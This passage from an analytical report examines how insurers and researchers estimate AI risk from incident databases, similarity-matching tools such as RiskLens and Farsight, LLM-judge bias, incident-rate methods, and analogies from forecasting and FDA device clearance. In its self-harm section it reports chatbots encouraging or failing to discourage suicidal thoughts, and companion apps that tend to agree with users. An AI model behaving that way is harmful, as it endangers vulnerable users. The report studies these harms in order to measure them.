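The incidents average nearly five reports each, so the model had probably trained on other reports about many of the test incidents. Russo and colleagues also trained it on reports in date order. It succeeded 92 percent of the time after training on the oldest 571 reports, 88 percent after 1,713 and 95 percent after all 2,855. These scores are lower but still far better than a keyword search's.

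The results are less encouraging for finding analogs. In one of the incidents, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. Two reports of it are easy to link because both mention Amazon, New Jersey and bear repellent. A furniture company planning to use robots in its warehouse would need to find the same incident using a description that contains none of those words. The details that make linking easy are mostly irrelevant to whether the company's robots could also puncture something dangerous.

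Zhang and colleagues tried linking on a much larger scale, with 264,776 news reports in Chinese and English. Their model compares two reports on seven categories, such as type of harm, and on the text of ten fields, such as the cause of the event. In a test against known incidents, it found 82 percent of the pairs that were about the same event, but only 51 percent of the pairs it linked were correct. The test was deliberately difficult, because the wrong pairs were ones that a search had ranked as very similar. Even so, the result shows how easily software mistakes two similar events for one.

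In an early version, these false links produced a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, because the software put two reports in the same group if a chain of links connected them. Zhang and colleagues then required each new report to link to every report already in the group. With this rule, the model scored 0.895 on a measure of how well its groups matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect. It still divided 351 incidents into 476 groups, so counting the groups would overestimate the number of incidents by 36 percent. On the full collection, it produced 54,386 groups.

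An insurer could make the same mistake when it looks for similar past incidents. If it starts with one relevant incident, adds everything similar to that, and then adds everything similar to the additions, it can end up with most of the database. Each incident it adds should involve a system that resembles its own chatbot.

### Warnings for people who build AI products

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name, from researchers at Google and elsewhere, that shows people past incidents while they write instructions for a language model. The tool compares the instructions with more than 3,000 AIID news reports and sorts the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. It displays the number of remotely relevant reports in an orange circle and the number of moderately relevant ones in a red circle. A larger number of similar reports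 is meant to signal a riskier product.

This is a poor measure of risk because Farsight counts news reports rather than incidents. One AIID incident can have as many as 58 reports, so a single famous case could make a product look more dangerous than ten obscure ones would. The count also leaves out similar products that have caused no trouble. Wang and colleagues call it a proxy. They set the cut-offs between the three groups after an experiment with 1,000 random sets of instructions, without using any data on which products later did harm.

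Farsight was more successful at helping people think of possible harms. In a study with 42 employees of a large technology company, participants listed the harms that an email summariser might cause, used a tool to examine a second product, and then listed the harms of an article summariser without help. On average, those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who had used a simpler version listed 3.0 more. A third group, which had used existing written guides, showed almost no change. Seven raters judged the additional harms to be about as likely and severe as the earlier ones. The tool also used language models to suggest uses and harms, so the past incidents may account for only part of the increase.

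Rao and colleagues also judged their tool, RiskRAG, by what users thought of it. RiskRAG finds similar incidents and similar models, and a language model turns these into a report on the risks of a particular model. Of 50 developers, 74 percent preferred such a report to the standard documentation when deciding whether to use a model in hiring. RiskRAG gives a risk higher priority if it applies to more of the model's uses and if it has already led to a real incident. This is a sensible way to decide which risks to read about first, but it favours the kinds of harm that journalists notice over those that go undetected, such as a biased credit score that no applicant can detect.

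### How RiskLens scores an incident

RiskLens, Tang and colleagues' tool, has been tested in more detail than any other method for matching products to incidents. It contains 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC. GPT-4o assigns the eight features from fixed lists, which include 32 application domains and 16 types of technology.

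The 50,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated to train the ranking model came from an early version of the collection, whose 9,688 products and 346 incidents can form about 3.4 million pairs. The tool's creators deliberately included pairs with both similar and dissimilar texts. They converted GPT-4o's average rating for each pair to a scale from 0 to 1, so an average of 4.2 out of 5 became 0.8.

The ranking model learns to predict that number. Its formula is a logistic regression, a common way to turn a weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1:

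$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i m_i + \beta_{\text{text}} \, s$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_i$ is the weight of that feature, $s$ is the similarity of the two texts, and $b$ is a constant. The table gives the learned weights and plausible values for the insurer's chatbot.

| Feature | Weight | The insurer's chatbot |
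|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Language model |
| Application domain | 1.058 | Insurance |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | Large company |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | Website |
| Output type | 0.762 | Generated text |
| Target user group | 0.650 | General public |
| Model class | 0.632 | Transformer |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | Text |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | Varies with the incident |

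Suppose a language model on a recruitment website turned away older applicants. This incident shares only the technology type and deployment setting with the insurer's chatbot, so its matches add 1.178 + 0.859 = 2.037 to the sum. Suppose that in another incident, an old rule-based program wrongly told policyholders their claims were invalid. This one shares only the application domain and target user group with the chatbot, so its matches add 1.058 + 0.650 = 1.708.

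If the texts are equally similar, the recruitment incident ranks higher by a modest 0.329. If the insurance incident scored 0.50, the recruitment incident would score 0.58. The insurance incident could rank higher only if its text similarity were about 0.65 greater than the recruitment incident's, a large difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

Many risk officers would probably find the insurance incident more useful because it involves the same kind of customer and mistake. RiskLens ranks it lower because GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings to pairs with the same technology. The weights don't reflect whether language models fail more often than rule-based programs. In the method that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the weights come from outcomes.

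The definition of relevance also influences the weights. One of GPT-4o's six ratings was for how well the application domains matched, so a shared domain raises the rating almost by definition. The weight of 1.058 therefore partly reflects the questions the researchers chose to ask.

The full model predicted GPT-4o's ratings quite closely. On 10,000 pairs not used in training, its average error was 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for a text-only version. But the researchers split the data by pair, so the same incidents appeared in both the training and test sets. With 346 incidents and 40,000 training pairs, each incident appeared in training about 116 times. The error would probably be larger for incidents that were not in the training data.

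### What the tests of RiskLens measured

Tang and colleagues ran three comparisons between RiskLens and a simpler method that ranks incidents by text similarity alone. In each, they gave GPT-4o one incident from each method without identifying the methods, and it chose the more relevant incident.

| Test | What the judge compared | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | The top five incidents for each of 50 products | 212 of 246 (86.2%) |
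| Later products | The top incident for each of 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026 | 128 of 150 (85.3%) |
| Model with 13 more features | Top incidents, under new judging criteria | 224 of 245 (91.4%) |

The judge's choices often seem reasonable. For an email marketing product, it chose RiskLens's suggestion, an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler method had suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa told a user to try a dangerous physical challenge. For a business intelligence product, the judge chose an incident about automated decisions to deny insurance cover over RiskLens's suggestion, which was about ChatGPT's use of conversations for training.

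The second test is good evidence that the ranking did not quickly become outdated. RiskLens won 42 of the 49 comparisons (85.7 percent) between the two methods' top suggestions in the first test, and its result on later products was almost the same. The products had changed considerably by then, with autonomous agents making up 1 percent of the earlier collection and 18 percent of the later one. The second test did not check how well the original categories described the new products, because GPT-4o had to choose one of the permitted values even if none fitted.

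The third result does not show that the 13 new features improved the tool, because the researchers changed the judging criteria at the same time. The new criteria included some of the same things that the new features describe, such as jurisdiction. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to judge the original model by the new criteria as well.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o chose the features, rated the training pairs and judged the results. If it gives too much weight to shared technology, for example, the ranking model learns to do the same, and GPT-4o then scores its results higher. The simpler method was not trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so it did not have this advantage.

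Other experiments show that such a bias can be large. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained small models on the answers, and then used the same three models as judges. They measured how much more often each judge preferred the small model trained on its own answers, relative to the average of the two judges in a pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average bias was 24 or 28 percent, depending on the small model. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was between −0.1 and 1.7 percent. A judge with two roles may therefore be heavily biased or hardly biased at all, so its bias needs to be tested.

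The comparison with RiskLens is imperfect because the judge in those experiments may have recognised its own writing style, whereas RiskLens only ranks incidents that other people wrote about. But the bias was worse for subjective questions, and whether an incident is relevant to a product is subjective.

Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments on 50 of the comparisons. One researcher judged the same comparisons, and a second verified the answers. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 86 percent, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 50 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 74 to 93 percent.

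This agreement is enough to rule out the possibility that RiskLens won only because of GPT-4o's errors. If people disagree with GPT-4o on 14 percent of comparisons, and it wrongly preferred RiskLens in all of those, people would still prefer RiskLens about 72 percent of the time. Even if they disagreed on 26 percent, they would prefer RiskLens 60 percent of the time. However, the people in this check created the tool and wrote the criteria GPT-4o used, so they may share its idea of relevance. Risk officers from several industries would be better judges.

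The simpler method was also a weak baseline, because any such tool would offer at least ordinary text similarity. Tang and colleagues did not compare RiskLens with Farsight, with Trustible's statements of purpose, or with a language model that reads the 50 most similar incidents and chooses the best five. They mention the last as a possible extension. When they designed the tool, the complete collection of incidents was too large for the model to read at once.

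### What users said makes an incident apply

The 21 people who tried RiskLens were mostly graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks, and revised the diagram after looking at incidents that the tool suggested. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including clarity and completeness. The study had no comparison group, and people who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks might well improve their plans without any tool. Farsight's study is stronger evidence in this respect because some of its participants used other materials.

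The participants' reasons for accepting or rejecting an incident are more informative than their ratings. One said that an incident about using personal data without permission would not apply to a company that already had its customers' consent, and that the rules differ between Europe and the United States. Others wanted to know whether the product would affect vulnerable people, what safeguards it already had, and whether the proposed remedies were feasible. One compared an incident with the scenario RiskLens had generated from it and found the two "a little bit disconnected".

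Tang and colleagues turned these comments into the 13 new features, but some of them have very little weight in the retrained model. Type of harm has a weight of 0.561 and failure mechanism 0.356, while existing safeguards has only 0.206 and country 0.087. If an incident has a score of 0.50, a match on safeguards raises it to 0.55, and a match on country raises it to 0.52.

The formula also handles safeguards badly, because it checks only whether the product and the incident have the same ones. Suppose a bank's chatbot misled customers even though staff reviewed its answers, and the insurer plans to launch a similar chatbot with no review. The incident gets a lower score because the safeguards differ, although the insurer's chatbot is probably more likely to mislead customers than the bank's was. The score would fall by the same amount if the insurer had stronger safeguards than the bank.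 A risk officer needs to know which system is safer, and a similarity score can't show that.

Tang and colleagues also recognise that recording a safeguard's existence does not show whether it would have stopped a particular failure. For instance, a filter for abusive language does not prevent wrong advice about flood insurance. They conclude that a person still has to decide whether each incident applies, and that a user who rules out an incident because of a safeguard may have learned something useful about the product.

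### Relevance and likelihood

None of these experiments tested whether the matched incidents help predict future ones. The report-linking studies tested whether software could find the right event, the Farsight study counted the harms people thought of, and the RiskLens tests recorded which of two incidents GPT-4o picked as more relevant.

RiskLens displays ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency next to each incident. Tang and colleagues do not explain how it produces the likelihood rating, and they did not compare any of the three ratings with what later happened to the products. Participants still found the ratings fairly useful, scoring them 3.8 out of 5 on average, and two said the ratings helped with setting priorities. The insurer might also use them to set priorities and spend its testing budget on the failures with the highest ratings, without any evidence that those failures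 are the most common.

A highly relevant past incident isn't necessarily likely to happen again. Suppose two past incidents both have a relevance score of 0.8 for the insurer's chatbot, but chatbots of this kind cause the first type of failure once in ten million conversations and the second once in a thousand. RiskLens would treat the two alike because its formula includes neither exposure nor the incident rate. It also shows five incidents by default, however low their scores, so a new kind of system gets as long a list as a familiar one.

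Asking experts to rate likelihood does not solve the problem either, because their ratings can differ widely. In the Farsight study, seven raters with experience of assessing AI products for possible harms rated the 989 harms that participants had listed, with three raters for each harm. The average kappa between two raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Wang and colleagues note that the raters were not specialists in the products' fields and did not belong to the groups most likely to suffer the harms. But with so little agreement, a tool that matched one rater's opinion would contradict another's, so researchers need actual outcomes to test it.

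Such a test would have to be large. Researchers could record a tool's likelihood ratings for 1,000 products at launch and check a year later which products had caused an incident. Suppose 20 of the 500 products rated most likely to cause an incident did so, and 10 of the other 500. Even if the ratings were worthless, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The researchers would also need to know how much people used each product, since popular products have more opportunities to fail and attract more reporters. Product Hunt lists many small products whose failures would probably never reach AIAAIC, so the researchers would have to get the outcomes from the companies.

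## Attempts to estimate incident rates from AI data

A relevance score does not measure how often the insurer's chatbot will cost a customer money. A few groups have tried to estimate rates of harm from AI, or at least to find out whether they are rising or falling. The most systematic method, by Mengesha and colleagues, combines incident records with surveys, company figures and official statistics.

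### Writing a question that can be answered with a count

To count cases of "dangerous advice from chatbots", researchers must first decide what qualifies. The method therefore begins with a question in a fixed format, called SORT after the initials of its four parts: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]? Mengesha and colleagues adapted SORT from PICO, a format that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

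The insurer could ask how many customer conversations with its chatbot about what a policy covers lead to a financial loss through wrong advice each calendar year. If it counted customers instead of conversations, someone who asked the same question three times would count once.

A question can be too narrow for the available records. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help may find few exact matches but many partial ones, such as cases where the person was an adult or survived. A high ratio of partial to exact matches suggests that the analyst should widen the question.

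The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure separately, for two successive periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census figures multiplied by the share of people who report scam calls in a survey |
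| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Specialists' guess at the number of attacks on banks |
| 4 | No estimate | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm and exposure. Even with an exact count of harm, the result is uncertain if the exposure is a guess. Incident repositories come in at the second tier, where they set a minimum for the harm. At current levels of reporting, this minimum is usually far below the estimate, so it rarely affects the result.

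The changes in the incident rate and in the exposure then determine the category.

| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

If the analyst cannot establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". The categories describe direction, not size, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows.

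### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know in how many of these a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AIID's 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025 were far too few for this, so they built their estimate from published figures, most of them about OpenAI's ChatGPT:

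1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18 percent were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 75 and 60 percent of web traffic to the main AI platforms. Scaling up for the other platforms gives 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to every week gives the number of relevant conversations.
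4. OpenAI also published results on how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about self-harm. From these, the researchers estimated a share of 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
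| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 44 percent lower |

The rate fell while the total rose, so the category is "mitigating".

The estimated rate depends almost entirely on the last step. The user numbers and the 0.15 percent are used to calculate both harm and exposure, so they largely cancel out when the analyst divides one by the other. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is the 60 percent used as an input. If the number of users were wrong by half in both years, the harm and exposure totals would be badly wrong, but the rate would stay the same. But an error in OpenAI's percentages would directly affect the rate.

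Those percentages come from conversations OpenAI called "challenging". A model that fails in 60 percent of difficult cases probably fails less often in ordinary ones, so the true number of harmful conversations could be well below 2.4 million. The downward trend is more credible than either rate, because the same problem affects both years. OpenAI also published some results only as graphs or relative changes. Its models can behave worse in long conversations.

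The biggest assumption is that OpenAI's figures apply to every other chatbot. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, so their figures may differ. Any error from this assumption affected the total more as ChatGPT's share of users shrank.

If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on other chatbots, and none of those chatbots improved on the 60 percent, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 0.42 instead of 0.33, and the number of harmful conversations would be about 5 million instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen, but by 30 percent instead of 44. A company running a companion app could not conclude that its own rate had fallen.

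The yearly averages also hide a sudden change. Repeating the calculation month by month shows harmful conversations peaking at about 600,000 in July 2025, then dropping to about 120,000 a month in the last quarter. That is below the 2024 monthly average of 200,000, even though the yearly total rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods misses a rise and fall within one of them.

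### What a weight of 58.6 percent means

The researchers gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They gave exposure a factor of 1.5. Both factors are rough judgments. They then used a computer to draw thousands of random values from the four ranges and sort each draw into a category. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

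With the same inputs, the rate falls by more than about 5 percent in roughly 82 percent of draws and rises by more than that in roughly 14 percent. The method subtracts the smaller share from the larger, divides the result, just under 70 percent, among the four categories, and puts the rest into "unclassifiable". This is deliberately cautious because the direction of the trend is uncertain, and it means that the 58.6 percent is not the probability that the rate fell.

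The researchers also drew random values for harm and exposure independently, although they calculated both from the same user numbers. This exaggerates the uncertainty about the rate. But the uncertainty factor they chose by judgment may not fully account for the possibility that OpenAI's test results poorly predict what happens in real conversations on other companies' chatbots.

### Fraud, cyberattacks and wrongful arrests

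Deliberate harm is harder to estimate, mainly because so few failed attacks become known. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, asked how many large financial companies suffer data breaches through cyberattacks that use AI. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches had no recorded company size, so the fall at large companies may only reflect which breaches had a recorded size and who contributed data that year.

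No source identified which breaches involved AI. The researchers assumed that all sophisticated attacks now involve AI, but they still had no count of attacks to use as the exposure, so the result was "unclassifiable". Nearly all recorded incidents at large companies were successful breaches, presumably because the companies dealt with failed attacks privately. The number of large financial companies, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500, is easier to estimate, but it hardly changes when attacks become more frequent.

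Even the number of victims of deepfake investment scams is very uncertain. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Only about 4,400 of these mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Estimates of the number of complaints about deepfake scams could therefore differ by a factor of 14, depending on which figure they use.

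Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Multiplying the cryptocurrency complaints by about 20 to account for unreported cases gives 1.24 million victims in 2025. This could be too high, because victims of large investment losses may complain more often than people who lost a little money to a misleading advertisement. The number of attempted scams is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues thought that attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but did not think the evidence was good enough to put the question in a category.

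Classifying voice-cloning fraud required using a rough measure of the population at risk instead of the number of people scammers had targeted. If scammers call each person more often, this measure makes each call look more dangerous.

Accidental harms can also be unclassifiable. Public records document only a few wrongful arrests a year after facial recognition errors. Seven US federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches over several years, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody publishes a complete count.

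### Forecasts of the number of incidents

Another approach is to forecast how many incidents the AIID will record. In 2025 a team fitted a Poisson regression to the database's yearly totals. In such a model, the expected count can grow by a constant percentage each year. The team allowed the growth rate to change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. To test the model, the team forecast the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, using only data from earlier years.

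| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% too low |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% too low |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% too low |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% too low |

In the three test years, the average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for a simple projection of recent growth. The team's 90 percent ranges contained all three recorded totals, but this is weak evidence that the ranges are reliable, because the team had adjusted the widths to fit those same years.

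The recorded total for 2025 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives 233 incidents for 2024, whereas the team used 215. Such revisions are normal for the AIID, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns, so records that editors added later may explain part of the shortfall for 2025. The forecast for 2025 also used some of that year's data, an advantage that the forecasts for the test years did not have.

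The model's median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, with a 90 percent range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. This assumes that recent growth continues and that the database works much as it did before. If the AIID's editors changed their rules or found more volunteers, the forecast could be wrong even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

Even a perfect forecast of the yearly total would not give the insurer an incident rate, because the total also depends on how much people use AI and what share of incidents the database records. The total also combines deepfake scams, car crashes and chatbot errors. The team split its forecast into seven types of risk, and expected 42 of the 302 incidents in 2025 to be of the type that includes system failures. To calculate a rate for customer-service chatbots from that number, the insurer would need to know how many of the 42 incidents involved such chatbots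 and how many conversations all customer-service chatbots held that year.

### An index of incidents and use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurance analysts at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company try to account directly for AI use by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of use between 2023 and 2025. They measure each with an index that averages several data series, most of them set to 1 in 2023.

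| Index | What goes into it | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID records, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on harmful content and banned accounts | 3.8 |
| Use | ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, text processed by models, and business spending on models | 19.3 |

Dividing the first index by the second gives 0.196, a fall of about 80 percent in incidents per unit of use. The analysts repeated the calculation leaving out one series at a time, and the 2025 ratio stayed between 0.11 and 0.31. When they also left out every pair, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants overall. The exception excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, so it relied on company figures that were mostly missing for 2023.

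This test shows that the fall does not depend on any single series, but it cannot detect a bias that several series share, such as growing under-reporting. The company figures have other problems. A banned account may represent harm that the company prevented, and a company that invests more in detection will find more violations even if its users' behavior does not change.

The results also depend heavily on which series is used to measure AI use. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of AIID records to spending fell to 8.7 percent of its 2023 value. But a company can spend more without having more conversations, for example by switching to a more expensive model. The only comparison within a single company used OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025. The moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only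 about 12 percent in a year, whereas the combined index implies a fall of more than half each year.

The evidence suggests that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but it does not show that AI has become five times as safe. The index also measures only relative change. Its value of 1 in 2023 could represent one incident per thousand conversations or one per million, so the insurer cannot use it to calculate a first-year probability.

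### Past losses for cost, tests for frequency

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers setting prices estimate the cost of failures from past AI incidents and from similar losses that did not involve AI, since false financial advice can cost a customer the same amount whether it comes from a chatbot or an employee. It recommends estimating how often failures occur from performance evaluations, in which testers run the actual system on realistic tasks and count its failures.

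The argument for tests is that past incident rates become outdated too quickly and are too general. When the report appeared, the length of tasks AI agents could complete without help was doubling roughly every four months. Two companies can also build chatbots on the same model but give them different instructions and safeguards. A test measures the specific chatbot a company is about to launch rather than an average across the industry.

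The insurer could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose tests find one wrong answer about flood cover in every 10,000 relevant conversations. With 200,000 such conversations a year, the insurer should expect 20 wrong answers a year. If 5 percent of these lead to a loss, and the insurer estimates from past cases that the average loss is $8,000, the expected cost is $8,000 a year. The insurer can't get the 5 percent figure from the tests or the incident records. It depends on how many customers believe the answer, act on it and then have a flood. If the true figure were 20 percent, the expected cost would be $32,000 a year.

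*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in a method for pricing insurance for AI agents. The method estimates the expected loss for each task from the customer, the value at risk and a log of the agent's actions. An agent may run the same command to delete a file in a test folder or a bank's records, but deleting the bank's records can cause a far larger loss.

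To check that their dollar amounts are realistic, they collected 31 public losses, most of which did not involve AI agents. These losses range from $812, for a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about fares, to $2.3 billion, for a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. They also matched 10,037 public cybersecurity incidents to the types of loss in their model, and all but one fitted at least one type. They explicitly do not use either collection to estimate how often agents cause losses.

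Xu and colleagues simulated customers whose failure probabilities were based on published benchmark results. Using the agent's actions and the customer's details reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. This is evidence against charging every customer the same price, but it doesn't show that an insurer could price real policies to within $569, because the simulation generated both the logs of the agents' actions and the expected losses from the same hidden probabilities. Xu and colleagues say that their results are not final insurance rates.

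Past losses are better evidence of cost than of frequency, but selective reporting can bias estimates of cost too. Suppose wrong advice from chatbots causes 990 losses of $1,000 and 10 losses of $100,000. If 1 percent of the small losses and half of the large ones become public, the records will contain about 10 small losses and 5 large ones. The average recorded loss will be about $34,000, while the true average is $1,990. An insurer that used the recorded average would charge about 17 times too much, even if it knew exactly how often losses happened.

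The largest losses may also be increasing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with recent lawsuits over deaths, each of which could settle for millions of dollars. An average based on old cases can therefore overestimate ordinary losses and underestimate the worst ones.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better test of using one system's incident rate to estimate another's, because both crashes and miles are on record. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required reports of certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them about property damage rather than injury. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell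 from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. Their method gave a weight of 91 percent to the "mitigating" category.

The 2024 crash rate would have predicted 2025 poorly. At 9.4 crashes per million miles, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports, 72 percent more than companies filed.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's 2025 mileage by scaling up the total for the driverless car company Waymo, which had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025. They estimated Waymo's share of all miles by averaging its 49 percent share of miles up to May 2025 and its 68 percent share of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a good estimate of the share of miles only if Waymo and its competitors crash equally often per mile. With 49 percent alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and with 68 percent alone, about 7.5. Both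 are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds with either figure.

Taken at face value, the same two shares imply that Waymo had 2.2 times as many crash reports per mile as all the other operators combined. An analyst who used Waymo's rate to predict its competitors' reports would have expected more than twice as many as they filed. That error is large for setting an insurance premium but small compared with the 100-fold difference between the insurer's two assumptions about reporting.

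The true difference may be smaller, because the two shares probably cover different periods. By May 2025 Waymo had driven about 71 million miles and the other operators about 74 million. Waymo then added roughly 100 million by December. Its share of miles would have stayed at 49 percent only if the other operators had driven more in those seven months than in all the years before. If they drove another 20 million miles, Waymo's share by December was about 64 percent, and its reported crash rate was about 1.2 times theirs.

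These figures compare Waymo with an average of its competitors. If one competitor had 2 crashes per million miles and another had 12, their average could be close to Waymo's rate even though Waymo's rate would be a poor estimate for either one. A proper test would compare individual operators in the same city over the same months.

Road conditions could explain much of any difference. Cars in city traffic encounter more junctions, cyclists and parked vehicles per mile than trucks on a motorway, so a company that operates mainly in cities may have more minor crashes even if its software is better. The reporting rule also covers crashes that someone else caused, such as when another driver rear-ends a stationary driverless car.

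Crash reporting is much more uniform than chatbot incident reporting because companies have the same legal duty to report, but one crash can still produce several reports if more than one company files or a company sends an update. Companies may also differ in how thoroughly they look for minor damage. Analysts should remove duplicates and compare crashes that are hard to miss, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

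A new operator could soon estimate its overall crash rate without relying on other companies' records. At 5.4 crashes per million miles, it would have about 27 crashes in its first 5 million miles, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly 50 percent. But if a type of crash happens once in 100 million miles, the operator would have a 95 percent chance of seeing none in those 5 million miles. It would still need its competitors' records to estimate that risk, and each competitor would have had only a few such crashes to base a rate on.

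## How well estimation from similar cases works in other fields

Forecasters, medical regulators and toxicologists also judge new cases by similar old ones. In some of these fields, researchers have checked the judgements against what happened later. Nobody has yet done this for customer-service chatbots.

### Forecasting how conflicts will end

People often forecast by analogy, but rarely in a systematic way. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure for experts predicting the outcome of a conflict, such as a strike. The expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each is to the present one, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present conflict. A second person then derives the forecast from these answers, for instance by taking the outcome matched to the most similar conflict, so the expert cannot overrule the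 analogies with a hunch.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance, and working together did not make the forecasts more accurate. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret than the 46 percent figure, because people with direct experience of a similar conflict might forecast better with any method.

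The 14-point difference comes from small samples, with about 60 forecasts by individual experts using analogies and about 96 using unaided judgement, so its 95 percent range is roughly −2 to 30 points. The evidence is weaker than that range suggests because all the forecasts concerned the same eight conflicts. However, a simplified version of the procedure again beat unaided judgement in a later test, in which 55 people with some expertise forecast whether very large projects would meet their objectives.

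In the original research, students who acted out the roles of the parties in each conflict made more accurate forecasts than experts who used analogies. Specialists in game theory did no better than chance. Role-playing is similar to testing the insurer's actual chatbot, because both involve trying out the case in question instead of looking for others like it.

Green and Armstrong's experts also had an easier task than the risk officer, because they had to pick one outcome from a short list. A method can do that well without giving a usable probability for an event that happens once in a million conversations.

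### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices for sale by comparing them with earlier ones. In a procedure called 510(k), a company names at least one device already on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must leave it just as safe and effective. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) reports that the FDA cleared more than 3,000 devices this way in 2022 and fewer than 200 through three other routes combined.

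The FDA publishes recalls of both new devices and their predicates, so researchers can test whether a predicate's record would have helped estimate the new device's probability of failure. The FDA does not calculate this estimate itself. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects or removes a device that breaks FDA rules, usually because of a fault or health hazard. Class I recalls involve a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

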